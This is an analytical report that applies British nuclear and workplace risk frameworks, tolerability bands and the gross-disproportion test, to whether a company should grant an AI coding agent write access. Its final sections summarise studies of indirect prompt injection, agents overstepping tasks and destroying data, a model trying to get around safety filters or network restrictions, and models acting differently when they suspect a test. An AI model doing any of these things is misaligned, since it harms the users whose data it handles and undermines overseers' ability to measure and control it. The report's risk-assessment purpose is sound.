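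The government promised an independent expert panel to settle what the bands mean for nuclear sites, particularly below the broadly acceptable boundary. The panel was not to revise the tolerability framework or the legal dose limits. It was due to report by June 2026, but ONR was still waiting for the findings when it opened its consultation on 27 July, and no report appears to have been published by early December.

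In its consultation document, ONR (2026) renamed the safety objectives "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that they guide inspectors' attention and are not targets for operators. Inspectors should not ask for further improvements below these levels. ONR also proposed raising the off-site figure from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, and the figure for on-site employees who don't work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv.

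The new off-site figure of 0.1 mSv a year no longer corresponds to a risk of 1 in a million. By the same arithmetic, it carries a risk of about 1 in 200,000, five times HSE's boundary, although the draft principles still describe the focus level as the edge of the broadly acceptable band. In setting the figure, ONR considered potential doses around existing and modern designs of nuclear facilities and how accurately people can measure doses. That may be a sensible way to allocate inspectors' time, but the figure is no longer based on what risk people find acceptable. ONR intends to update the framework again once it has the panel's findings.

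Renaming the boundary is still an improvement, and anyone sorting agent capabilities into risk bands could copy it. HSE has always held that duty-holders must take reasonably practicable measures even in the lowest band. A company's security team could likewise stop reviewing low-risk permissions without telling engineers they may drop cheap controls.

### Risk thresholds for AI

No regulator appears to have set an equivalent of the 1 in a million figure for AI agents. The closest proposals concern whole models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways of deciding when a model is too dangerous. A "capability threshold" describes something the model can do (an ability, in this report's terms), while a risk threshold directly sets the maximum acceptable risk. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a system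 can add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably. Companies should therefore define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could inform decisions more directly.

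ONR did something similar when it converted a chance of death into a dose, but it could calculate the dose from an estimate of deaths per sievert. There is no agreed figure for how much a given capability adds to the chance of a disaster, so an AI company that says its capability threshold corresponds to some level of risk is relying on judgement.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. They argued for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data on such fast-changing systems will be limited. Like these, the thresholds companies have published mostly concern what a model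 can do. They don't settle whether to grant the engineers' request, because the agent runs on the same model whether or not it can write to the live database.

### Bands for an agent's permissions

HSE has already set risk bands without using probabilities of death. In 2001 Britain had two kinds of limit for harmful substances that workers might inhale. For a substance with serious effects and no identifiable safe level, HSE treated the maximum exposure limit as the edge of the unacceptable band, and employers had to keep exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. For a substance with minimal risk at some known level, a different standard marked a point close to or inside the broadly acceptable band. Neither limit was expressed as a probability of harm, because the data were often too poor to calculate one.

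Permissions could be sorted similarly, by what they let an agent access. The table below sorts the permissions of the company's agent by how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people would be exposed and how quickly it would happen. The bands are illustrative, and no law prescribes them.

| Permission | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | Who is exposed | Time in which to stop it | Band |
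|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit source code that an engineer reviews before release | Wasted work | Yes, from earlier versions | The engineering team | Hours or days | Broadly acceptable |
| Spend up to £200 a day | Loss of £200 a day | Sometimes | The company | One day | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Query a copy of the customer database | Staff see personal details they should not | No | Every customer in the copy | Minutes | Tolerable if ALARP |
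| Send e-mail outside the company | False or offensive messages | No | Anyone who receives them | Seconds | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Write to selected live tables, with a snapshot before each change | Wrong orders until someone restores the data | Mostly | Customers in those tables | Seconds | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Write to every live table and to the backups | Permanent loss of all customer records | No | Every customer | Seconds | Intolerable |
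| Control a factory press while people work at it, with no independent guard | Death or serious injury | No | Workers at the press | Under a second | Intolerable |

Write access appears twice because its band depends on the details of the grant. If the agent's account can also reach the backups, the company should refuse the engineers' request. If it can't, and the access covers only selected tables with snapshots, the request falls in the middle band and the company can consider further controls. The press is the only entry that ALARP law would normally cover.

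The table leaves out likelihood, so it ranks hazards rather than risks. It may rank a permission too high if it could do terrible damage but almost never would, and too low if it causes minor trouble every day. ONR lets its inspectors concentrate on the hazard where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. This seems right for agents too, at least until somebody has measured how often they fail.

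A company that wanted numerical limits could borrow ONR's sliding scale. Suppose it decided that the most it could tolerate was losing ten customer records once a year. It could then tolerate losing 100 records once in ten years, and all of its million records once in 100,000 years. No realistic test could show that an agent fails so rarely, so the company would have to protect the records another way, such as by keeping backups where the agent cannot reach them.

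The engineers might ask for wider access for one afternoon to deal with an emergency. ONR accepts that periods of higher risk are sometimes necessary, but its draft says that a short duration should never be the only argument for allowing them. Inspectors should also be wary of operators who keep extending the period because the work isn't finished. A software company can easily keep extending temporary permissions for the same reason.

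It also makes sense to be stricter about new permissions than existing ones. HSE advises against most new housing near major chemical sites if the residents' annual risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the general upper limit for the public. Refusing planning permission costs little compared with making an existing development safer. Similarly, a company can easily refuse an agent write access now, but removing it a year later could be hard if engineers have built their whole repair process around it.

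### Permissions that are dangerous together

Sorting permissions one at a time fails when they interact, as database queries and e-mail do. Each is in the middle band, but an agent with both could leak every customer's details, either by mistake or because someone had hidden an instruction in text it was asked to read. Nobody can retrieve the data afterwards, so the pair arguably belongs in the top band unless something independent of the agent checks what leaves the company.

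Combined permissions pose a different problem from the mistake that Stanley and colleagues found in chemical plants. If ten permissions each use up the agent's whole allowance of risk, the total is ten times too high, but the company can correct this by giving each a smaller share. When two permissions combine, they create a new kind of accident that appears in neither assessment, so dividing the allowance doesn't help.

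The company would therefore have to assign a risk band to the whole set of permissions an agent holds. It can't examine every combination, since 20 permissions make 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets. It would be more practical to mark every permission that gives access to sensitive data and every permission that can send something outside, and examine any agent that has at least one of each. This would catch the e-mail problem but could miss other dangerous combinations. The company should also repeat the check whenever it adds a permission, even one in the bottom band.

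### One model, millions of copies

A risk can also look negligible for each user and be intolerable overall. Suppose a million people who live alone let an agent run their heating, and each has a 1 in a million chance per year of dying because of the agent. Each person's risk is at the edge of the broadly acceptable band, but on average one person dies each year.

If the deaths are unrelated, the agent resembles the gas supply, which also killed some people every year but posed a low average risk. But copies of one model share its flaws. Suppose instead that once in 1,000 years a faulty update kills 1,000 of the million users at once. The average is still one death a year, and each person's risk is 1 in a million. But an accident that kills more than 50 people would happen five times as often as HSE's criterion allows.

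That criterion was not designed for software, so the factor of five shouldn't be taken literally. The comparison does show that individual risk alone isn't enough to judge how dangerous a widely used model is. Most agents can't kill anyone, but the same reasoning applies to deleted records or emptied bank accounts.

Scale also affects who can apply the bands. A company that deploys 20 agents sees only its own small share of the risk, and might reasonably put it in the bottom band. Only the developer, or a regulator with access to the developer's figures, can see how many copies have the same permission and might fail together, so it would make little sense to ask each deployer to assess societal risk. The developer could assess it before offering a permission to everyone, and could release updates in stages so that a flaw reaches fewer copies before somebody notices it.

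### Who may set the limits

ONR expects operators to choose their own measures of risk, and its framework has no legal status. HSE says the boundaries between its bands came from much deliberation and negotiation, and its criterion for mass accidents comes from a judgement by ministers. Fingleton wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to set the national standard. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds for AI.

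Ministers answer to voters, but they may have interests of their own. Stirling and Johnstone suggest that the nuclear reforms are partly a response to military pressure, since maintaining Britain's submarine-building base costs more than £5 billion a year. A government counting on AI for economic growth would be open to a similar suspicion. An independent regulator could reduce this problem if it published its reasoning and gave the people exposed to the risk a chance to object.

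A company has a better claim to set limits on losses that fall only on itself than on losses that fall on its customers. Whether to accept losing £200 a day to a careless agent is mostly its own decision. But customers bear part of the risk of write access and get little of the benefit. HSE's stricter limit for the public suggests that the company should accept less risk on their behalf than on its own. Until a regulator sets a limit, the company could at least publish the permissions it will not grant, so that customers who find the list too short can leave.

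## The gross-disproportion test applied to a permission

Suppose the company would let the coding agent write only to selected live tables, with a snapshot before each change and no access to the backups. The engineers' request then falls in the middle band, where the company needs a way to tell when the cost of a further control becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* reduces the test to a formula. A duty-holder may refuse a measure only if

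*cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor*

The cost is the measure's cost to the duty-holder, and the benefit is the expected harm it prevents, both in pounds. The disproportion factor is the most the duty-holder must spend to prevent one pound of expected harm. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses the same formula with a factor of 1, so the two methods disagree only about measures whose ratio of cost to benefit is between 1 and the disproportion factor.

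HSE does not accept this kind of calculation by itself as an ALARP case. A duty-holder also may not use one to argue against a statutory duty, justify an intolerable risk, or avoid relevant good practice without an alternative that is at least as effective.

### The chemical plant

HSE illustrates the formula with a chemical plant that might explode. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years. To find the benefit of eliminating the risk, HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by a value per casualty, by the annual chance and by 25.

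| Harm | People | Value per person (2003 prices) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

The benefit is so small because the explosion, which would do about £37 million of harm, has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the plant's life. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here. At a factor of 10, it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000 on eliminating the risk. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

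These values are more than twenty years old. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of this is the human cost, and the rest is financial, such as lost output. At the new value, the 20 deaths alone come to £11,320. HSE now sorts injuries into different categories, but if the injury values had risen at the same rate as the value for a death, the total benefit would be about £15,700 and the spending limit about £157,000.

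The example also leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits further in the future. HSE applies an effective rate of 1.5% a year to health and safety benefits and 3.5% to costs, on the grounds that people value safety more as their living standards rise. Discounting would cut the £9,283 to about £7,700 at 1.5% and about £6,100 at 3.5%. The choice of rate hardly matters for a permission that the company reviews every year.

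### Where factors of 2, 3 and 10 come from

No court has set a disproportion factor. The usual figures come from HSE's submission to the Sizewell B inquiry, which proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's nuclear inspectors used these factors as their starting point.

The factor rises with the risk because of Lord Justice Tucker's remark in Edwards that cost counts for less as the risk grows. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of hazardous installations, links the factor to the tolerability bands. The factor is at least 1 and possibly at least 2 close to the broadly acceptable band, and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable band. Inspectors use their professional judgement in between.

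Other organisations have chosen different figures. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for Network Rail and the rail regulator, lists a factor of 3 for high-speed rail in Britain, 3 to 8 for a Canadian railway, and 1 to 100 for an energy company, depending on the risk to the individual. An Irish railway instead adjusts the value of a death, tripling it if the railway had the main duty of care, leaving it unchanged if the victim shared that duty, and halving it if the victim was acting illegally. The multiplier therefore depends on responsibility rather than the size of the risk. This idea is interesting for agents because an agent's user may share the blame for an accident.

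UKOPA, the trade body for British pipeline operators, recommends a gross-disproportion factor of 10 to members that have not set their own. Its *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) illustrates the test with fictional pipelines. In a suburb, 100 metres of protective slabs would cost £3,125 a year over 40 years and prevent 0.000364 casualties a year. That is about £8.6 million per casualty, 3.4 times the £2.5 million that UKOPA assigns to preventing a death, so the cost is not grossly disproportionate. On a rural pipeline that needs 300 metres of slabs, the ratio is 10.1, and replacing the same stretch with thicker pipe gives 24.9. UKOPA rejects the thicker pipe but calls the rural slabs borderline, and tells the operator to check that all its assumptions are cautious before rejecting the slabs.

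HSE suggests looking at the factors people have applied to similar hazards, but nobody seems to have published any for agents' permissions. A company could start from a factor of 10 and justify any reduction, as HSE expects of the chemical plant. It should choose the factor before it calculates any ratios, because otherwise whoever wants the permission can pick a factor that gets it approved.

### Which costs count

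A duty-holder may count what it costs to install, operate and maintain a measure and to train people to use it, but HSE limits this to necessary costs and excludes "gold plating". Ongoing productivity losses also count. HSE gives the example of a new guard that makes a machine less efficient, and a step that makes an agent wait for approval is similar. The company may therefore count the time engineers spend reading the agent's requests or, if it withholds write access, repairing records by hand.

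If work on an oil platform only delays production by a few months, HSE lets the operator count the cost of the delay but not the value of the oil, which is still in the field. Likewise, if approval means that a customer's record is corrected at noon instead of nine, the company can count only the cost of those three hours.

The formula excludes the company's ability to pay and any costs to other people. ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), the rail regulator's guidance, excludes inconvenience to passengers unless the duty-holder has to pay for it, such as through compensation. A customer who waits longer for a repair is in the same position, so the formula leaves out part of what people lose when a company withholds a useful permission.

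Any money that a measure saves the duty-holder comes off its cost. Adding the savings to the benefit instead can change whether the measure is required. Suppose a better snapshot tool costs £100,000 a year, saves the company £40,000 in restoring its own data, and spares customers £10,000 of harm. HSE's method gives (100,000 − 40,000) ÷ 10,000, which is 6. Arup found that Network Rail's tool for level crossings added savings to the benefits, which here would give 100,000 ÷ (10,000 + 40,000), or 2. At a disproportion factor of 3, the company could refuse the tool on the first calculation but not on the second.

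HSE's method makes more sense, because the disproportion factor multiplies everything on the benefit side. The factor is meant to protect the people who bear the risk, and they gain nothing if the company values its own savings at three times their worth. Network Rail has since developed a tool that follows the industry's guidance more closely.

### The engineers' request in figures

The figures in this example are invented. The agent runs 10,000 repair sessions a year. Each session has a 1 in 20,000 chance of permanently destroying data, perhaps because nobody notices the fault until a later snapshot has replaced the last sound one. Such a loss happens once every two years on average. Each time, 20,000 customers lose £20 each in missed orders and wasted time, which is £400,000 of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is £200,000 a year.

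The company first considers having an engineer approve every write. This takes four minutes and costs £3 per session, or £30,000 a year. The engineers catch 80% of the destructive writes, which prevents £160,000 of harm. The ratio of cost to benefit is 0.19, so the test requires approval, which would also pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

That leaves £40,000 of expected harm a year, which the company could remove by withholding write access. Engineers would then make the repairs themselves at £25 each, or £250,000 a year. They would no longer spend £30,000 on approvals, so withholding access would cost a further £220,000, which is 5.5 times the harm it removes. At a factor of 3, the company may grant the engineers' request as long as they approve each write, but at a factor of 10 it has to turn the request down.

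The result is very sensitive to how often the agent fails.

| Chance of destroying data, per session | Approval: cost ÷ benefit | Harm left after approval, per year | Withholding: cost ÷ benefit | Must the company withhold access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 1.9 | £4,000 | 55 | No, at a factor of 3 or 10 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.19 | £40,000 | 5.5 | Only at a factor of 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.02 | £400,000 | 0.55 | Yes, at any factor |

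At a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, withholding access costs less than the harm it prevents, so the dispute over the disproportion factor doesn't change the decision. With a factor of 3, the company can grant access only if the agent fails less often than about once in 10,900 sessions, and with a factor of 10, less often than about once in 36,400. The company therefore needs to know the failure rate to within a factor of two or three, which may be harder than choosing the disproportion factor.

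### What could change the answer

HSE would probably not accept that a ratio of 5.5 clearly passes the test, even with a disproportion factor of 3. The inputs to such a calculation can easily be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. When they can, HSE is not convinced by a ratio that is less than 3 times the disproportion factor, unless the duty-holder has already used the most pessimistic values. The company's ratio is only 1.8 times the disproportion factor, so it would need a ratio above 9, or evidence that 1 in 20,000 is already a pessimistic estimate. HSE warns that frequency estimates for major accidents may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

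The starting point also affects the result. The calculation compared withholding access with a system that already includes approval. If the company had compared withholding access with an agent that needs no approval, withholding would have cost £250,000 and prevented the full £200,000 of harm. The ratio would be 1.25, and withholding would be required even at a factor of 3. HSE normally compares each option with the present situation, but for a new installation it starts from an option known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. New permissions resemble new installations, so write access with approval seems the right starting point. It also prevents a company from justifying a weak control by comparing it with having no controls at all.

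If the engineers stop reading what they approve and catch only 20% of the destructive writes, approval still passes easily, with a ratio of 0.75. But £160,000 of harm remains, and the ratio for withholding access drops to about 1.4, so at a factor of 3 the company would have to withhold access. If it grants the permission because of the approval step, it should check occasionally that the step works, for example by slipping in a few faulty requests.

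Engineers who repair records by hand can also destroy data, and that harm must be subtracted from the benefit of withholding access from the agent. HSE applies the same reasoning to a fan that protects workers from fumes by blowing them outside, where they put the public at risk. If the engineers' mistakes would do £20,000 of harm a year, withholding access prevents a net £20,000 of harm instead of £40,000. The ratio of cost to benefit doubles to 11, so the company could grant the permission even with a disproportion factor of 10. If the engineers would do more harm than the agent with approval, withholding access makes customers worse off.

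Finally, the company can withhold access to some tables and grant it to others. Suppose a tenth of the repairs involve payment records and these account for half of the remaining harm. Withholding access to the payment tables alone would cost £22,000 and prevent £20,000 of harm. The ratio is 1.1, so the company would have to withhold access at either factor. For the other tables the ratio rises to 9.9, so the company could easily justify granting access at a factor of 3, but the decision would be borderline at 10. ORR wants duty-holders to apply the test to each activity separately, as with the mine roads in Edwards.

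### Paying more than the harm is worth

At a factor of 10 the company would have to spend £220,000 to prevent £40,000 of harm. To an economist this looks like a waste of £180,000. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve this apparent conflict between ALARP and conventional cost-benefit analysis. Someone who cares a great deal about safety can also object, because the same £220,000 would prevent five and a half times as much harm if the company could find other measures with a ratio of 1.

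HSE estimates that employers bear only £111,200 of the cost of a workplace death, about 5%, while the victims and their families bear most of the rest. A company that looked only at its own losses would therefore spend far too little on safety. This is a reason to count the harm to other people in full, which a factor of 1 already does, but not to count it three or ten times.

A better reason for a factor above 1 is that the customers never agreed to the risk and get little in return. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a £20 gain to the company cancels out a £20 loss to a customer, which many people would find unfair. This argument doesn't establish whether the factor should be 2 or 10, and it is weaker if the company pays the customers back.

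HSE adds that a higher factor partly compensates for imprecise estimates. This is reasonable, but it fits poorly with how HSE sets the factor. The factor rises with the level of risk, while HSE notes that uncertainty is usually greatest for unlikely but severe events. The company could also count the same caution twice. If it triples its estimate of the failure rate to be safe and then applies a factor of 10, it is agreeing to spend up to £30 for each £1 of harm prevented, by its best estimate. It would be clearer to use either best estimates with a factor that allows for uncertainty or pessimistic estimates with a smaller factor, and to record which. HSE wants cautious inputs in any case, so a company under a real ALARP duty would have less choice.

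Other critics are more worried about how such rules work in practice. The United States has a related rule for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires the nuclear industry to keep doses below the legal limits where possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed abolishing the 50-year-old rule. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, who thinks the rule was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into ever stricter precautions. She also thinks the word "reasonable" was ambiguous.

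Fingleton describes something similar in Britain. The designers of a Japanese reactor added expensive filters to its ventilation, which cut emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters spared each person at most 0.0001 mSv a year. At a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, that reduces a person's annual risk of death by 1 in 200 million, which is worth about a penny at HSE's current value. Doubling that value because the death is from cancer, as HSE did in 2003, and applying a factor of 10 would still justify spending only about 23p a year for each person exposed. The existing test would therefore have rejected the filters unless they protected an enormous number of people.

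The filters are therefore weak evidence against the factor. They better support another of Fingleton's findings, that the nuclear industry makes little use of cost-benefit analysis and relies mostly on qualitative arguments. He also reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme, under the present law, by insisting on proportionate earthquake protection for a new building. ONR likewise blames disproportionate outcomes on how industry and regulators have interpreted the law, and maintains that the framework itself supports fit-for-purpose solutions. A software company could make the same mistake if its security team kept adding approval steps without estimating what they prevent.

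Those who want a permission can also abuse the calculation. In the database case, they are the engineers, who also know how long a manual repair takes. If they put the cost of a repair at £50 when it is really £25, the cost of withholding access rises from £220,000 to £470,000 and the ratio from 5.5 to almost 12, enough to get them the permission even at a factor of 10. HSE tells its inspectors to challenge costs that look excessive. A company with no inspector should have somebody outside the engineering team check the figures, preferably against records of past repairs.

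### Putting a price on data, privacy and money

HSE's monetary values cover only deaths, injuries and illness, but the formula works for any harm that can be given a monetary value. For chemical sites, where the law also protects the environment, HSE already counts avoided environmental damage as a benefit.

Money is the simplest case, since a pound stolen from a customer's account is a pound of harm, but refunds complicate it a little. A company that always refunds its customers might claim that the loss is its own, so preventing it is a saving and the factor doesn't apply. That reasoning would let a company escape most of its duty by promising refunds. HSE avoids this problem in its own values by offsetting payments between parties, so the harm to society is the same whoever ends up paying. A company could do the same by valuing the customer's loss before any refund and leaving the refund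 out of its savings. It could still use a lower factor for losses that it reliably repays.

Lost data has a replacement cost if somebody can recreate it. The £20 per customer in the example might cover half an hour of re-entering details and a small allowance for orders that never arrived. If nobody can recreate the data, as with family photographs or the only record of an experiment, the company has to estimate what it was worth to its owner instead. That value will vary widely between owners, so an average may greatly understate the loss to a few of them.

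Privacy is even harder to value, because a leak can do harm without costing anyone money. The value of preventing a death comes partly from surveys that ask what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. Researchers could ask similar questions about leaks, but the answers would probably depend on the wording. People may offer very little to keep their address private yet demand a lot to let a company publish it. They also can't easily foresee what a stranger might do with the information in ten years.

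The company can often avoid putting an exact price on the harm by working backwards. Suppose a filter on the agent's outgoing e-mail costs £50,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of leaking 20,000 customers' details by one percentage point. On average it spares 200 customers a year, at £250 each. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must install the filter if a leak does at least £25 of harm per customer. With a factor of 3, the threshold is about £83. The company then only has to decide whether the harm reaches the threshold. A leak of medical records almost certainly would, but a leak of delivery preferences may well not.

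It is less clear that factors of 3 and 10 should carry over to these harms. HSE developed them for risks to life, and nobody can compensate a person for being killed. A late order is a much smaller harm, and a refund may satisfy the customer. A company could keep the factor close to 1 for losses it can make good and reserve 10 for permanent ones, such as leaked medical records. There is some precedent for treating kinds of harm differently, since HSE counted a death from cancer as twice as bad as other deaths. But HSE adjusted the value of the harm, not the factor. If a company sets a high value on a leak because it is irreversible, and then raises the factor for the same reason, it counts the irreversibility twice.

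## How well the risk of an agent with a given tool can be measured

In the worked example, the decision on write access depended on a failure rate that the company had assumed. The company could tolerate at most about one loss in 10,900 sessions at a disproportion factor of 3, or one in 36,400 at a factor of 10. With a real agent, it would have to find out how likely and how severe a loss would be.

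Severity is the easier of the two to measure because it depends largely on things the company can inspect. The company can count the customers in the tables the agent's account can reach, check how long it keeps snapshots, and try restoring one. It can still misjudge severity. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known losses. In 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026 an agent running in the coding tool Cursor erased the live database of the business PocketOS, along with a backup on the same storage volume. Anyone who assumed the backup would survive would have badly underestimated the severity.

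Cases like these show that an accident can happen, but not how often. Estimating the rate also requires the number of sessions in which similar agents had similar access and did no damage. No public count of those sessions seems to exist, so the company would have to run its own trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose each session has the same small chance *p* of destroying data, whatever happened in the others. The chance that *n* sessions in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

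*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 20,000, the company needs about 60,000 clean trials. The two limits in the worked example would require about 32,700 and 109,200 clean trials. The agent runs 10,000 repair sessions a year, so collecting 60,000 trials from live use would take six years and expose customers to the risk in the meantime. The company would therefore have to run most of the trials on the copy of the database.

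An agent that meets the requirement may also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 60,000, three times better than required, it has only a 37% chance of completing 60,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 200,000, the chance is 74%. A single failure doesn't prove that the agent is unsafe, but it raises the required number of trials to about 95,000.

Published tests are usually far smaller. In one part of the experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), three coding agents each worked on five code repositories, and none of the 15 runs included a successful destructive command. The paper gives upper limits of 20% and 22% for the true rate, depending on the statistical method, and the rule of three also gives 20%. These results therefore can't rule out successful destructive commands in one run out of five.

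The rule also works only if the company notices every failure. If its checks catch only half of them, it needs 120,000 trials with no detected failures instead of 60,000. The trials also have to vary as much as the real work does. If the company ran the same ten repairs 6,000 times each, it would learn very little about any other repair.

### Attackers who adapt

The database agent reads text written by outsiders, such as the notes customers attach to their orders. Someone could hide an instruction there, hoping the agent will obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and they have measured it more thoroughly than any other kind of agent failure.

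*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools such as e-mail or payment services, and in 2.5% of attempts against coding agents. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, not as real-world frequencies.

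To estimate how likely the agent is to fail, the company needs to know how often people try to attack it, even if it has an accurate success rate for those attacks. If one session in 400 contained a hostile instruction and 2% of these instructions worked, the agent would fail once in 20,000 sessions. If only one session in 40,000 contained one, the agent would fail once in 2 million sessions at the same success rate. The number of attempts is also unstable, since someone who finds an instruction that works has good reason to use it again.

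The success rate of attacks also varies with the tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its own report on testing the model, gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded against several Anthropic models. The figures below are for models that reasoned at length before acting and had no extra safeguards.

| What the agent was using | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
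|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | 7.03% | 0.45% | 0.56% |
| A computer's graphical interface | 7.14% | 0.82% | 0.54% |
| A web browser | 31.5% | 29.7% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 was about 66 times as vulnerable in a browser as with coding tools. Part of this difference may come from the attackers, because Anthropic used an automated attacker for the first two rows and attacks by professional testers for the third. Either way, a company could not have predicted from the coding figure alone how the same model would do in a browser. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3% of such scenarios.

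The chance of a successful attack also rises with the number of attempts. On a separate set of attacks, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, but an attacker allowed 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success.

A model that resists weaker attackers may still fail against a stronger one. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had teams of AI agents attack models in 100 invented scenarios. The goal was to make the model take an action unrelated to its task, though not necessarily a harmful one. When three weaker models attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with up to 150 tries per scenario, it resisted every attack in all 100 scenarios. Argon resisted attacks from itself in 87 scenarios, but in only 66 when the attacker had the full budget of 320 tries. These tests left out the defences Google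 normally puts around the model.

The first test found no failures, so the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 3%. With a better attacker and the same number of tries, the rate was 13%. The calculation was correct, but it covers only chance variation in the sample, not attackers who weren't in the test. Attackers will also have better models next year.

### Harm without an attacker

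The engineers are probably more worried about an agent that oversteps its task without any harmful intent. Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios to measure this and ran four coding products on them about 7,500 times. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords. Across the benchmark, agents took unauthorised actions in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so the company would have to test the complete agent, not just the model.

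The wording of the request also made a large difference. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios when they didn't. A tester who writes careful instructions may therefore measure a much lower risk than an engineer would face after typing only "fix the duplicate orders".

Every scenario in this benchmark contains a trap, so the rates are higher than a company should expect from everyday work. The problem is worse in *SNARE* (2026), which steers its tests towards the scenarios where agents overstep most. Its rates run from 4.8% to 57.2%, and the highest is for OpenHands running on the model GLM-5, although OpenHands was the most cautious product in the benchmark by Qu and colleagues. Tests like these are good at finding weaknesses, but their rates can't be used as the likelihood in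 an ALARP calculation.

Records of real use avoid the artificial traps but have other problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real coding sessions and reports a figure of 10.2% for "self-initiated overreach". In some of these cases, the agent treated a question about the code as permission to change it. The figure appears to be a share of the episodes in which something went wrong, not of all sessions, so it doesn't give the chance that a session goes wrong.

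Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Opus 5 comes closer to giving a rate. The model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). But a repair session could easily take 50 completions, so 0.01% of completions would mean about one session in 200. Most of these attempts were nothing like deleting a database, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task. The figure also includes only the attempts that the monitoring caught.

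### New versions and simulated worlds

Even if the company completes its 60,000 trials, the failure rate it measured may not hold once the developer replaces the model, because the new version can be worse. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection, although its safeguards closed the gap in practice. A change of settings can also reduce the risk with one tool and raise it with another. In Anthropic's coding tests, letting Opus 4.8 reason at length cut the success rate of attacks from 17.4% to 7.0%, but in the browser tests it raised the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%.

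A model may also behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. If an agent is more careful when it expects to be graded, trials will make it look safer than it is. Opus 5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested less often than other recent Claude models did, but Anthropic doesn't know why, and its analysis of the model's internal activity found cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a grader without saying so.

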